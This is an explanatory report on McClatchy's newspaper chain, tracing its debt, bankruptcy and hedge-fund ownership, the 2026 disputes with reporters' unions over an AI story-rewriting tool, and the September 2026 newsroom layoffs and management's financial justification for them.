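# McClatchy's newsroom layoffs before its November 2026 AI restructuring plan

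## McClatchy, its owner and its cuts up to the end of 2025

McClatchy is an American newspaper company that publishes about 30 local papers, including the Miami Herald, The Kansas City Star, The Charlotte Observer and The Sacramento Bee. Its owner is Chatham Asset Management, a New Jersey hedge fund. On September 10, 2026, McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionized journalists and media workers at 17 publications, according to the union's count in *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (NewsGuild-CWA, 2026). Managers lost their jobs too, but the company never published how many. On November 6, executives told the remaining staff that the company's survival depended on rebuilding it around artificial intelligence, according to *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI* (Keierleber, 2026).

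By the time of the September layoffs, McClatchy had been shrinking for years. It had gone through a takeover that left it heavily in debt, a bankruptcy, and several rounds of cuts. This history affects how credible the reasons its managers gave in 2026 are.

### The chain and its papers

The business dates from February 1857, when The Daily Bee, now The Sacramento Bee, first appeared in California. James McClatchy, an Irish immigrant, became its editor within months, and five generations of the family followed.

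McClatchy owns about 30 papers, though counts differ slightly. Keierleber gives 29 dailies in 14 states, while Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content*, gives 30 newspapers. Both numbers may be slightly out of date, because McClatchy sold its papers in Columbus and Macon, Georgia, in July 2026. The counts were similar in 2019. Poynter (2019), the news site of a journalism institute, reported 29 dailies that February, and Roberts (2019) referred to 30 newsrooms in an October company memo, *Staying local and becoming MORE essential*.

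A newsroom divides its work into beats, which are subjects or institutions that one reporter covers continuously, such as city hall, the school board or the courts. A beat reporter reads the agendas and knows the clerks, and so notices changes that a colleague sent to a single meeting would usually miss. Editors assign and check the work, and managers above them set budgets and hire.

This division also determines who belongs to the union. The NewsGuild-CWA represents McClatchy workers through local guilds, and "guild member" here means anyone covered by one of its contracts (reporters, photographers, columnists and some other staff). There were roughly 225 to 300 guild members before the September layoffs, which cut more than 90 of them. The range is calculated from two estimates of the share cut, about 40 percent according to NewsGuild-CWA and about 30 percent according to Noveck (2026)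 in *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close*. By Mills Rodrigo's count, 17 McClatchy papers have a union and 13 do not. Union figures for layoffs are therefore minimums, because they leave out managers, most editors and everyone at the non-union papers. Union membership had grown since the bankruptcy, when NewsGuild-CWA's *McClatchy bankruptcy is another warning* (2020) put it at approximately 150 employees at six publications. The local guilds cannot bargain together, as a union steward complained in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026), even though the company sets many policies centrally. As a result, job protections vary from one paper to the next.

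### How a local paper earns money

For most of the twentieth century, local papers made their money by selling copies to readers and advertising to businesses and individuals. The advertising ranged from department-store pages to classifieds, the small paid notices for jobs, cars and apartments. Classifieds moved to the internet first. Social media and changing habits then scattered the audience, as Noveck recounts for the Associated Press. Local papers now rely on a shrinking amount of advertising and on what the trade calls consumer revenue, the money readers pay, chiefly for subscriptions.

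Tony Hunter, McClatchy's chief executive since 2020, set out the company's approach to that money in a May 2021 slide presentation, *The New McClatchy* (Hunter, 2021). The company planned to get as much as it could from print, move print readers to digital subscriptions while losing little revenue, and make digital-only subscriptions more profitable. Much of this depended on price. McClatchy had tested price increases of 25 to 135 percent on digital-only subscribers. The increases averaged 79 percent, and only 4.6 percent more subscribers left than in a comparison group whose price stayed the same.

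A manager would find this attractive because the higher price raises revenue even after the extra cancellations. At $10 a month, 100 subscribers bring in $1,000. If the price rises to $17.90 and an extra 4.6 of them cancel, the remaining 95.4 bring in about $1,708, or 71 percent more. But a test of this kind counts only cancellations by existing subscribers. It doesn't measure how many new ones will sign up at the higher price, and Hunter listed price tests on new customers as work still to come. It also doesn't measure what happens if the increases continue for years while the product gets thinner. By September 2026, the company reported that consumer revenue had fallen 41 percent in five years. Print subscriptions were declining across the industry, so the drop can't simply be blamed on the pricing, but the tests had clearly not found a lasting source of growth.

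### Knight Ridder, the debt and the bankruptcy

In 2006 McClatchy, which owned 12 dailies, bought Knight Ridder, which owned 32. It paid $4.5 billion and took on $2 billion of Knight Ridder's debt. It resold 12 of the papers to satisfy antitrust regulators and soon afterwards sold its own largest title, the Minneapolis Star Tribune. The purchase brought in the Miami Herald, The Kansas City Star, The Charlotte Observer, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram and a respected Washington bureau. Within two years a recession had sped up the loss of print advertising, and the company had to service debt it had taken on when revenues were higher.

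In the spring of 2017 McClatchy still owed $873.7 million, much of it from the Knight Ridder deal a decade earlier, Poynter (2017) reported. It had just lost $95.6 million in a single quarter, partly because of a one-time accounting charge. Digital revenue was growing by 11.7 percent, too slowly to make up for the decline in print. To deal with the gap, the company cut roughly 40 percent of its workforce between 2016 and 2019, according to regulatory filings summarized in the Miami Herald's *McClatchy’s new hedge fund owner followed a similar path*, a September 2020 article by a Sacramento Bee reporter about his own employer. As part of that reduction, it offered voluntary buyouts to about 450 employees in February 2019. All of this happened before the hedge fund Chatham took control, which complicates any account that dates the newsrooms' decline from its arrival.

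McClatchy filed for bankruptcy protection on February 13, 2020. Its largest unsecured creditor, with a claim of over $530 million, was the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, the federal agency that takes over failing companies' pension plans (The Desk, *McClatchy union comments on bankruptcy filing*). Poynter (2020) attributed the filing to heavy debt and a 2020 pension payment that the company could not make. The newspapers still made money. Nieman Lab, a Harvard-based site on the news business, put earnings before interest, tax and similar charges at more than $70 million a year. Craig Forman, the departing chief executive, argued that without the old obligations the papers could operate profitably on a cash basis and invest more in developing the business. His argument was a fair reading of the 2020 accounts, although the small rise in earnings just before the filing was the first in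 eight years.

### Chatham takes over

Chatham had begun investing in McClatchy in 2009. By April 2019 it held almost a quarter of the shares and was the company's largest lender. Its position as lender gave it the advantage in the bankruptcy auction, because a lender may bid with the debt the bankrupt company owes it. Of Chatham's $312 million offer, $263 million was debt that it gave up in return for ownership, and $49 million was cash. The family's control ended, and on September 4, 2020, the company became privately owned, with Hunter in charge.

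The rival bidder was Alden Global Capital, a hedge fund with a reputation for cutting newspaper staff. A court filing showed that Alden considered eliminating about 1,000 jobs, more than a third of McClatchy's workforce. Chatham promised to keep every employee through the transition and to maintain pay and benefits for at least a year.

It was unclear what Chatham would do after that year. KCUR (2020), Kansas City's public radio station, said that funds making such purchases usually buy cheaply, cut reporting staff and hope to sell at a profit. Postmedia, the Canadian chain in which Chatham took a 65 percent stake in 2016, had shed almost 40 percent of its workforce by 2020. But McClatchy had shrunk by about as much over roughly the same years while still under family control. Christopher Waddell, a journalism professor, told the Miami Herald that Alden, another fund, cut to increase profits,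 while Chatham cut to keep loss-making papers running. Postmedia's chief executive said that Chatham stayed out of daily operations altogether.

Six years on, Chatham still owns the chain. After the September layoffs, Dudley (2026) suggested in *Whither McClatchy, a once great newspaper company* that Chatham might be preparing to sell or dismantle it, but this is a columnist's inference from the cuts. Debt is also an issue again. Keierleber writes of "heavy debt obligations" in 2026 without giving a sum, and because McClatchy no longer has public shareholders, it doesn't publish quarterly filings like those that supplied the older figures.

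### Cuts from 2020 to 2025

The first departures of 2020 came during the bankruptcy, before Chatham owned the company. In May, McClatchy removed the publisher and the editor of The News Tribune in Tacoma, Washington, who had 57 years in newspapers between them, according to *The McClatchy merry-go-round is losing horses and riders* by Fitzpatrick (2020), a blogger and former Kansas City newspaperman. The company did not lay off journalists when the pandemic struck, even though its second-quarter advertising revenue was down 46 percent from the year before.

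The earliest dated cuts under Chatham came in July 2023, when McClatchy laid off three editorial cartoonists on one day: Jack Ohman in Sacramento, Kevin Siers in Charlotte and Joel Pett in Lexington, Kentucky. They held local jobs, though not reporting jobs. That November, McClatchy sold its printing plant in Charlotte. In March 2024, it announced that it would stop using the Associated Press, the news agency that supplies papers with national and foreign stories. This saved money without removing any McClatchy journalists, but it left the papers more dependent on stories from the company's central teams.

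The next round of layoffs was at magazines. Chatham also owned the former publisher of the National Enquirer. In 2020 the analyst Ken Doctor saw no financial sense in combining Chatham's other media holdings with McClatchy to cut costs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chatham announces plan to buy newspaper publisher McClatchy* (2020). But in December 2024 Chatham merged the magazine business into McClatchy and renamed the combined company McClatchy Media. Five months later the company announced that it was closing four magazines, In Touch, Life & Style, Closer and First for Women, and laid off their staffs.

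In November 2025, McClatchy shut its Washington bureau, disbanded its entire real-time news team and cut dozens of other jobs "across the organization," according to *McClatchy's Machine Mindset* (Korach, 2026). The article appeared in the media newsletter Status, which had first reported the cuts.

The Washington bureau was the best known of the three losses. Its reporters had made their name before the Iraq War, when Knight Ridder still owned the bureau, by doubting the government's case for invasion while much of the press repeated it. Poynter (2015) called the bureau legendary for that work. By the 2020s it also did local work for readers in places like Sacramento and Fresno, because their senators and representatives work in Washington and few local papers can afford to keep a reporter there. In January 2024 Columbia Journalism Review cited a count of eight print reporters covering the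 capital for California newspapers, two of whom worked for McClatchy.

A real-time desk quickly writes articles about breaking events and widely shared stories for any site in a chain to publish. Descriptions of what McClatchy abolished vary. Korach writes of the real-time operation, Columbia Journalism Review of a national news team, and Tofel (2026), in *McClatchy, Cutting Newsrooms, Says the Quiet Part Out Loud*, of the chain's breaking-news desk. These may well be overlapping names for the same group, so it would be unwise to count them as separate closures.

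The bureau and the real-time desk were central teams, not part of any one paper's staff. Korach's summary does not break down the "dozens of jobs" by role or location. "Across the organization" could cover advertising, technology and the surviving magazines as well as newsrooms, and some local reporters may have been among those cut.

### The claim of maintained investment

On the day of the September 2026 layoffs, Greg Farmer, the executive vice president for local news, told staff in a memo that for five years McClatchy had "made a deliberate choice to maintain our investment in local news reporters." He went on to treat those five years as a failed experiment. In his account, the company had kept paying for local reporting but subscribers had not responded, so it would have to stop paying for some of it.

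Read narrowly, the claim fits most of what happened between 2021 and 2025. Cartoonists, magazine staffs, Washington correspondents and real-time writers would not count as local news reporters in a newspaper budget. Hunter's 2021 presentation also listed investment in "local, essential news" among the company's plans, next to a line about re-engineering its costs. The record looks much as it would if the company had protected its city hall reporters by cutting nearly everything around them. The main reason for doubt is the unplaced jobs of November 2025.

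Tofel, a former newspaper and nonprofit news executive, disputes the claim on different grounds. McClatchy said its local news spending had remained "largely flat." Prices rose by a bit over 20 percent in the same period, so Tofel counts flat spending as a cut of about that size. The budget did shrink in real terms, though by some 17 or 18 percent. The number of reporters may not have fallen by that much, because a company can keep its headcount on a flat budget by letting wages fall behind prices. Pay was one of the grievances when journalists at the Idaho Statesman walked out in May 2026. A yearly count of local reporters would be better evidence than total spending.

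Even if the number of local reporters did hold steady, the five years are a poor test of whether local reporting keeps subscribers. Readers pay for a whole paper, and this one was losing its cartoons, its Associated Press stories and finally its Washington coverage. Digital subscribers also faced the price increases described above. Farmer's claim may be accurate about the local reporting budget, but it leaves out too much of what changed for subscribers.

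### Timeline, November 2025 to November 2026

- **November 2025:** McClatchy closes its Washington bureau, abolishes its real-time news operation and cuts dozens of other jobs.
- **Mid-December 2025:** On a video call about a new contract, executives tell union leaders how extensively they want to use AI in the newsroom.
- **March 17, 2026:** Managers discuss the content scaling agent, an AI tool that rewrites reporters' finished stories for other uses, at a staff meeting that Smith (2026), in *The Scapegoat*, describes from reporting by TheWrap.
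- **May 26, 2026:** Idaho Statesman journalists walk off the job over wages, contract talks and AI, according to the Boise television station KIVI.
- **July 2026:** Guild members in Washington State and Idaho ratify a contract with limits on AI, as Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy’s Post-Layoff Future* (2026) recounts. McClatchy sells its two Georgia papers.
- **August 2026:** Journalists at the Centre Daily Times in State College, Pennsylvania, unionize and ratify an agreement with AI protections.
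- **September 10, 2026:** McClatchy lays off more than 90 guild members at 17 publications, as well as managers.
- **October 11, 2026:** The laid-off Idaho Statesman journalists reach their last scheduled day.
- **November 6, 2026:** Executives present Project Catalyst, the AI-centered restructuring, to staff at a virtual town hall.

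## The AI writing tool and the union disputes of 2026

McClatchy began 2026 with fewer people to write for its websites and a new tool for producing web content, the content scaling agent (CSA). The tool appeared first at a few papers, including the Miami Herald and the Centre Daily Times, and reached more newsrooms in March, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. The company already had a bot that had written about Miami home sales since 2021, and a later tool that combined summaries of several stories into lists called "curations". With the CSA, McClatchy was rewriting individual stories and, at some papers, putting the reporter's name on the rewritten version.

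### How the tool works

An editor, or sometimes a reporter, imports the web address of one or more stories from a McClatchy site, then picks up to five target audiences, a format and a length between 200 and 1,500 words. Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes the new version in the paper's house style. TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*, which drew on screenshots of the tool, describes several formats. A "What to Know" summary reduces the story to bullet points. A "discover explainer" runs 400 to 800 words and uses phrases chosen to do well on Google. The tool can also write a video script for the reporter to perform. Under company rules, a person must review the text before it goes online.

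The CSA is supposed to work only from the story it receives, according to Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at The Sacramento Bee and vice chair of its union, who spoke to the public radio station CapRadio (2026). This restriction reduces the risk of invented details, which a language model can produce to fill gaps when it has no source text. The model can still garble the source, though, and its output may be outdated if the facts have changed since the reporter wrote. McClatchy was also experimenting with giving the tool reporters' notes, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *Newspaper Chain's Reporters Withhold Their Bylines to Protest 'AI-Assisted' Articles*. That would make the CSA a drafting tool, since no finished story would exist yet.

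A Miami Herald story shows the AI tool's ordinary use. On April 9, 2026, the paper published an article of nearly 1,100 words by Howard Cohen about how Publix, a Florida grocery chain, might retire the scales its customers have used for decades to weigh themselves. Eight days later, a "What to Know" version appeared, with 212 words, including the AI disclaimer, and a link to Cohen's article.

A reporter at The News Tribune in Tacoma wrote a light feature about a local man who takes his golden retriever, Buddy, around in a motorcycle sidecar. A few weeks later, a second version appeared on the paper's own site with whole paragraphs subtly reworded and the reporter's byline removed. The original told local readers that Buddy lived in Gig Harbor, while the rewrite was aimed at the wider internet, as Columbia Journalism Review recounted in January. Kristine Sherred, the paper's food reporter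 and a union leader, described it as a test on the reporters' work that nobody had told them about in advance. When they asked why, senior newsroom staff confirmed that they were doing such things but, by Sherred's account, said little more. A Northwest Labor Press excerpt, published by Phillips in *WHAT WE'RE READING*, identifies the tool as the CSA. If so, the test took place some months before most newsrooms had heard of the tool.

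Much of the argument over the tool is about the difference between a reader's value to advertisers and their likelihood of subscribing. A reader in Ohio who clicks on the dog story is worth about as much to an advertiser as one in Tacoma, but is very unlikely to subscribe to The News Tribune.

### What managers expected from it

On March 17, Eric Nelson, the vice president of local news, told staff, "We need more stories and we need more inventory." Inventory is the space a publisher can sell to advertisers, and each page view adds to it. The CSA can turn each story a reporter writes into several articles. Nelson said that some of the new versions had done better than the originals. Executives also hoped that publishing more would bring in subscribers.

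McClatchy also argued that the tool would save time. Its labor negotiator told the Sacramento guild that journalists would be free to do more original reporting if they didn't have to make alternate versions by hand, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Erroneous AI* (2026). But the tool saves time only if someone would otherwise have written those versions. If nobody was going to write a second article about the Publix scales, the CSA saved no time on it and gave an editor another article to check.

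In June, Straight Arrow's *Frenemies?* described a recording of a staff town hall at which Hunter, the chief executive, said that visits to the papers' sites had fallen 40 percent. Hunter attributed half of the drop to people using AI answer services instead of Google, and half to the AI summaries that Google now shows above its links. Executives at the meeting also warned reluctant journalists that their jobs depended on accepting AI-written articles.

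The CSA wrote four of the company's top five articles in April, the reporter Mark Keierleber says in What's New in Publishing's *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*. But the executives also told staff that the number of digital subscribers had begun to fall. Keierleber concludes that the tool attracts clicks but does little to build loyalty. That is plausible, but the fall could equally have come from Google or from years of price increases, and nobody has published figures on whether people who arrive through a CSA article go on to subscribe. Michael Lycklama, a sports reporter who chairs the union at the Idaho Statesman, told TheWrap that staff who asked how the company knew its AI was working couldn't get a real answer.

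One of Keierleber's examples could support either side. A Centre Daily Times reporter had written that the Pennsylvania Military Museum would stay closed for renovation until the following year. Before Memorial Day weekend, when people search for such places, the paper used the tool to produce an article saying the museum was still closed. The article contained almost no new information, but a family planning a visit might have found it useful.

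### What the reporters objected to

The byline caused the most anger. Nelson wanted reporters' names on CSA articles because they showed "authority" to Google, which would then rank the articles higher. Lange thought the company was using the reporters' credibility to prop up a tool they didn't believe in. Kathy Vetter, McClatchy's chief of staff for local news, thought that the reporters had done the work and that crediting the AI played that down. Vetter had a point about the reporting, but readers also take a byline to mean that the named reporter chose the words and takes responsibility for them, and in a CSA article the reporter may have done neither.

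Lange's beat made the objection more personal. Since 2024, Lange had documented every traffic death on Sacramento's city streets, which meant interviewing bereaved families and asking for their trust. Lange did not want to have to tell them that the paper might also feed their story to a chatbot.

The best-documented harm from an AI error came from the older curations tool. In June 2025, an AI-compiled list on the Idaho Statesman's site reported that Clairvoyant Brewing, in Boise, was closing. The brewery had announced its closure in January but reversed the decision in February, and the Statesman had reported both correctly. A co-owner told the Seattle paper The Stranger that sales had since been down 20 to 50 percent, depending on the month. The list most likely drew on the January story and missed the later one. Confining a tool to a paper's own reporting does not prevent this kind of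 error.

The CSA's most serious known error was in an article the Bee published in April about sexual assault allegations against Eric Swalwell, then a member of Congress. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different accusers. The reporters on the original story had reviewed the CSA article and missed the error. An editor removed the sentence, but the paper ran no correction. Farmer, the local news executive, said that the journalists had confirmed the article was factual and that the change dealt with an unclear attribution among four anonymous witnesses. Even by Farmer's account, the reviewers had missed a sentence that could mislead readers about which woman said what.

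These cases don't establish an error rate. Union members found mistakes in many of the dozens of curations they reviewed, but they were looking for mistakes and had no comparable sample of articles written by people. The union also says in The NewsGuild's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI* that fixing the model's errors was taking up reporters' and editors' time. Several McClatchy journalists told Keierleber the same, but neither side has published a count of hours.

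### From the December call to the byline strikes

The guilds in Washington State and Idaho had been bargaining over new contracts since mid-2025. They wanted labels on AI content, human review and a guarantee that AI would not replace reporters. Union leaders joined the mid-December video call expecting a routine session and heard plans that, in Korach's account, went far beyond what most newsrooms were doing with AI. Some came away thinking the company was preparing to replace journalists.

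The points of conflict became clearer over the winter. McClatchy wanted to be able to publish AI-generated stories without human involvement and to keep the right to create AI impersonations of its reporters for photos, podcasts and videos, TheWrap reported. Bryan Clark, an opinion writer at the Statesman and a union officer, said the company constantly stressed flexibility. A flat ban on synthetic images might have stopped a paper from simulating a flood to show who was at risk, so the union sought to ban only synthetic images and video that a reasonable viewer could take for real.

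A disagreement over the word "substantially" held up the clause on human review. The union's draft required human direction and editorial review for any content "created by Generative AI." McClatchy wanted it to cover only content "substantially created" that way, which would have exempted lightly generated material from review. By February the company was offering to apply the requirement to content that "substantially relies" on the work of humans, as the public broadcaster NWPB (2026) reported. Under that version, a CSA article would need review because it comes entirely from a reporter's story, but an article that AI assembled from outside material might not. The two sides had reached a tentative agreement along these lines by early April, and Clark thought it would probably limit the use of the CSA at the Northwest papers.

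The guild in Sacramento had ratified a contract with AI provisions in February. It learned about the CSA on March 20, after an editor asked a reporter to check an AI summary of the reporter's own article. The guild requested a meeting the same day. On March 27, 31 of its 35 members sent management a letter invoking their contractual right to withhold their bylines in advance. Chris Fusco, the executive editor, met union leaders on April 1 and confirmed that the Bee would not put reporters' names on CSA stories.

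Reporters at other papers followed. Julie K. Brown, the Miami Herald reporter known for exposing Jeffrey Epstein's abuse of young women, was among those who withheld their bylines. Mills Rodrigo found that managers in many newsrooms honored the byline strike. But what readers saw depended on the local contract, as TheWrap and Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026) documented that spring.

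| Paper | Credit on CSA stories | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Centre Daily Times | "Reporting by" the reporter, "produced with AI assistance" | No union at the time |
| Miami Herald | "Produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter | Contract gives reporters control over bylines |
| The Sacramento Bee | "Edited by" an editor, "produced with AI assistance" | Reporters withheld their names |
| The Wichita Eagle and The News & Observer | The reporter's ordinary byline | Reporters had reworked the drafts, according to Vetter |

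A byline strike could not stop the articles from being published. Vetter said at the March meeting that McClatchy owned the reporters' work and that an editor could repurpose a story and sign it instead. The protest did deny the company an endorsement and may have hurt its Google ranking. Reporters in Idaho worried that withholding their names would leave them behind in page views, which newsroom leaders track.

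### Grievances and the May walkouts

In April the guilds at the Miami Herald, The Sacramento Bee, The Kansas City Star and the Idaho Statesman also filed grievances over the CSA, as did the Washington State guild. A grievance is a formal claim that management has broken the contract, and an outside arbitrator may decide it if the two sides can't settle. The guilds' contracts required advance notice of major technological change, normally 30 days, and they said McClatchy had introduced the tool without it.

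The company had published AI summaries for years, so it could have argued that the CSA was just a better version of those. The guilds would have answered that no earlier tool had rewritten a reporter's story for five audiences. Even a clear win for the guilds might have brought little, since a notice clause only requires the company to warn staff before going ahead. Stronger clauses can do more. In November 2025 an arbitrator found that two of Politico's AI features had violated its union contract, and Politico later agreed not to revive the one that had produced unedited live summaries of political events, according to The NewsGuild's *Newsletter*.

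On May 26, journalists walked out for a day at four Washington papers (The News Tribune, The Olympian, The Bellingham Herald and the Tri-City Herald) and at the Idaho Statesman. Their guilds represented 52 people. Weeks earlier they had filed unfair labor practice charges accusing McClatchy of bargaining in bad faith, partly by keeping the real decision-makers out of negotiations. West (2026) reports in *McClatchy newspaper reporters in Washington strike for higher pay, better AI regulations* that the strike was about AI and the freedom to pursue stories that take time, but the deadlock was over pay. The Washington guild wanted a minimum salary of $53,000 for existing staff, and the company would not go above $52,000. About a third of the guild's members earned less than $50,000. Sherred linked pay to AI, saying that McClatchy claimed in negotiations to be short of money and then spent money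 on AI.

The guilds announced on June 29 that members had ratified three-year agreements, although Columbia Journalism Review dates the ratification to July. The agreements raise pay by 7.2 to 15.5 percent over the term. The salary floor for current staff, the figure in dispute, stayed at the company's $52,000 despite the strike. The two sides had tentatively settled some of the AI language before April, so the strike did not produce all of it. In Salish Current's *Bellingham Herald union members ratify new contract after strike* (2026), Bellingham reporter Jack Belcher called the AI language "pretty good" and the whole deal a rough compromise.

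### What the contracts forbid and allow

The Washington and Idaho agreement has the broadest protections. McClatchy may not use AI to replace guild members or cut their hours, and AI may not do their work without direct oversight from union journalists, according to The Stand's *Workers at five PNW newspapers ratify contract* (2026). KNKX's *Pacific Northwest newspapers secure contract with McClatchy* (2026) reports that the agreement also bans AI impersonation of reporters and requires McClatchy to tell readers about AI-generated content. The company also can't discipline members for a chatbot's mistakes, which would matter to a reporter who had approved something like the Swalwell article.

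The agreement still allows the CSA to rewrite stories under a union journalist's supervision. The duty to inform readers does not settle how much a person must rewrite an AI draft before it counts as ordinary copy. Vetter had said in March that heavily reworked versions might need no AI label. The agreement also bars mandatory production quotas in performance reviews, but that ban does not stop managers from watching page views.

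The ban on replacement has a larger gap. If a paper lays off its education reporter and stops covering the school board, AI has not taken over the job because nobody is doing it, and the clause gives the guild little basis for a grievance. If the paper then published AI-written reports on board meetings, the guild would have a strong case. The dispute would be harder to settle if the paper dropped the beat and filled the space with AI versions of other reporters' stories. The paper might publish as many stories as before with less reporting, and an arbitrator would have to decide whether the tool had replaced the reporter or only filled the reporter's space on the website.

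The CSA prompted staff at the Centre Daily Times to unionize. The paper had been an early test site, and in February McClatchy began putting real reporters' names on articles that had previously carried a generic AI credit. Staff started discussing a union in late April, after reading about the protests elsewhere, and all of them signed cards within two weeks. Their first contract, ratified in August, covered eight people. According to The NewsGuild's *Centre Daily Times journalists of Central Pennsylvania win first contract*, it lets them withhold their bylines from AI-assisted stories without penalty and entitles them to at least 30 days' notice of a major technological change. The byline term addresses the Idaho reporters' fear of being punished for refusing. McClatchy can still publish the articles under both terms, and the union's list of contract highlights includes no ban on replacing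 staff.

Under Sacramento's contract, the introduction of AI cannot "directly" lead to layoffs, Lange told Columbia Journalism Review. The clearest breach would be a manager installing the CSA and dismissing an employee because the software now did that person's job. Lange thought the word "directly" left a lot of wiggle room. A company might spend heavily on AI, decide that it could afford fewer reporters, and attribute the cuts to falling subscriptions. AI would then be part of the cause, but only indirectly. To win a dispute, the guild would have to prove why managers made the cuts, and the managers would hold most of the evidence.

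## The layoffs of September 10, 2026 and the company's reasons

The contracts the guilds won over the summer limited McClatchy's use of AI, but their known terms still allowed it to cut staff for other reasons. It did so on Thursday, September 10, weeks after staff at the Centre Daily Times ratified their first contract.

### How the day went

Managers began telling employees about the layoffs that morning, and everyone losing a job was told the same day, according to Noveck. At The Charlotte Observer, Amber Gaudet had just published a long investigation of a log-cabin company that allegedly defrauded would-be homeowners. She and about seven colleagues were laid off later that morning. The North Carolina Press Association was due to honor several of them at an awards ceremony within hours, according to *The McClatchy Massacre* by LoGiurato (2026).

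Several employees described the process to LoGiurato as haphazard. The timing in Charlotte fits that description, and so does the experience of the Idaho Statesman. McClatchy fired ten journalists and three editors there, Luchetta and Oppie report in *McClatchy lays off more than half of Idaho Statesman newsroom* (2026). Michael Lycklama, the paper's union chair, told Mills Rodrigo that staff got "no kind of plan or roadmap" for the future, though managers may have had a plan they didn't share.

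The explanations staff received all referred to readers. In Lexington, Kentucky, management emailed staff that it was reorganizing the newsroom to match "changing subscriber interests" and the ways people now follow local news. Alex Acquisto, a health and politics reporter and guild representative who lost her job that day, shared the email with a public radio reporter, according to WKYU's *McClatchy guts Lexington Herald-Leader newsroom, among nationwide layoffs* (2026). According to NewsGuild-CWA, an investigative reporter in Tacoma had helped show how city policy failed one especially violent street, and was told that readers didn't care.

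The fullest explanation was Greg Farmer's memo to staff, sent after the notifications. Katie Robertson of The New York Times posted it publicly, and Patton's *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* (2026) covered it by mid-afternoon in California. The company did not respond to the Associated Press, Kentucky's public radio or, later, Mills Rodrigo, so outsiders know its reasons mostly from internal messages that employees passed on.

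Almost three weeks after the layoffs, Lewis (2026) pointed out in *The really big story that eluded Miami's biggest news team*, a column in the rival Miami Today, that national outlets had covered the Miami Herald's cuts but the Herald had not.

### Notice and severance

The journalists laid off in Lexington had two weeks' notice. The last day for Piper Hansen, the Herald-Leader's business reporter, was September 25, according to *Herald-Leader biz reporter Hansen among the layoffs* (Roush, 2026). In Idaho the last day was October 11, a month after the announcement, the Boise television newsroom Idaho News 6 reported. The dates may differ because each guild negotiates separately.

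Two weeks' notice is short for a layoff of this size, but it was probably legal. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act generally requires 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but it counts job losses at each site separately. If a site stays open, the law applies only when at least 50 people there lose their jobs. The Miami Herald's cut, the largest reported, was well below that. A company can therefore lay off many people across small newsrooms without triggering the law.

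McClatchy did not announce any severance terms.

### Farmer's argument

Farmer wrote that consumer revenue was down 41 percent, while local news costs had stayed largely flat. "We cannot continue investing where subscriber interest does not support the investment," he wrote. He said the remaining money would go to journalism that subscribers valued and other publishers would find hard to copy.

The arithmetic supports his argument. Suppose consumer revenue was once $100 and local news cost $40 (the second number is invented). Each dollar from readers then had to cover 40 cents of local news costs. With revenue at $59 and costs still at $40, each dollar has to cover about 68 cents. The increase is about 69 percent whatever the starting cost, because 100 divided by 59 is about 1.69. To get back to 40 cents, the company would have to cut local news spending by 41 percent. It laid off 30 to 40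 percent of guild members, which is close to that figure, although guild members are only part of the payroll.

His argument also doesn't depend on local reporting having driven anyone away. A manager could accept that Google and the decline of print caused most of the financial damage and still decide that the newsroom had to shrink because the money was gone. Publishers can also see which articles subscribers open and which ones people read just before they sign up. If reports on zoning meetings do badly by both measures, shifting the money to coverage that does better might keep more journalists employed in the long run. McClatchy also says it had already tried the alternative for five years.

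### The period of the 41 percent

Farmer was writing about "the past five years," and Tofel takes the 41 percent to cover the same period. That period would start in about 2021, when Hunter presented his plans for higher subscription prices. Patton says the figure comes from an internal analysis. McClatchy has not published it, so it is unclear exactly when the period starts and ends, and how the figure accounts for the magazines that joined the company in December 2024.

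A 41 percent fall over five years is about 10 percent a year, compounded. Assuming the company counted in ordinary dollars, consumer revenue roughly halved after inflation. Prices rose by a little over 20 percent, so the $59 left of every $100 in revenue would buy only about what $49 bought at the beginning.

The decline had begun earlier. In the second quarter of 2018, McClatchy's audience revenue, which also came mainly from subscriptions, was down 5.7 percent, according to MediaPost's *To Cut Costs, McClatchy Lays Off 3.5% Of Staff*. At that rate, the company would have lost about a quarter of this revenue in five years. McClatchy was cutting its workforce heavily in 2018, yet it lost considerably more than that during the later period, when it says it protected local reporters. This comparison slightly favors Farmer, but a single quarter is weak evidence, and digital-only revenue was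 still growing by 21.8 percent in 2018.

### Did local reporting fail to keep subscribers?

The 41 percent fall in revenue is good evidence that McClatchy had less money to spend. It is much weaker evidence that local reporting had failed to hold subscribers, because nobody knows how far revenue would have fallen with fewer reporters. If the fall would have been 55 percent, the reporting was keeping many subscribers, but if it would have been 42 percent, Farmer was right that the reporting had failed to hold them.

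McClatchy knew how to investigate a question like this, as its price tests showed. It could have tested reporting in a similar way, for example by adding education reporters at some papers and not at others, and it may have done so. But the figures that became public are totals for the whole chain, with no comparison group.

A chain-wide total also combines print and digital revenue, which moved in different directions for at least part of the period. Suppose that print brought in $80 of the original $100 and digital $20. If print revenue then fell by 60 percent, to $32, and digital revenue grew by 35 percent, to $27, the total would be $59. Consumer revenue would be down 41 percent even though digital revenue had grown. But if print and digital had each started at $50, the same total could come from print falling by half and digital by about a third. Local reporting would look rather successful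 online in the first case but not in the second, and McClatchy has not published the split between print and digital.

There is some reason to think that print accounts for most of the loss. Earlier in 2026, executives told staff that the number of digital subscribers had begun to fall, which suggests that it had held steady or grown for much of the five years. Some of the print decline may also have come from readers switching to digital, since moving them there was company policy. A reader who replaces a $500 print subscription with a $150 digital one remains a subscriber but brings in 70 percent less revenue. The company's net loss is smaller than that drop in revenue because it no longer has to print and deliver that reader's paper.

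The price increases are harder to connect to the fall in revenue, because they raised revenue in the company's own tests. For revenue to fall by 41 percent despite them, a great many people must have left or moved to cheaper plans.

Hunter told staff in June that visits had dropped 40 percent, which he attributes to lost search traffic. Fewer visitors means fewer potential subscribers, however good the reporting is. But Google only began showing AI summaries widely in 2024, so they can't explain the first half of the decline. They could have made the decline much worse in the last two years, when the company was deciding what to cut.

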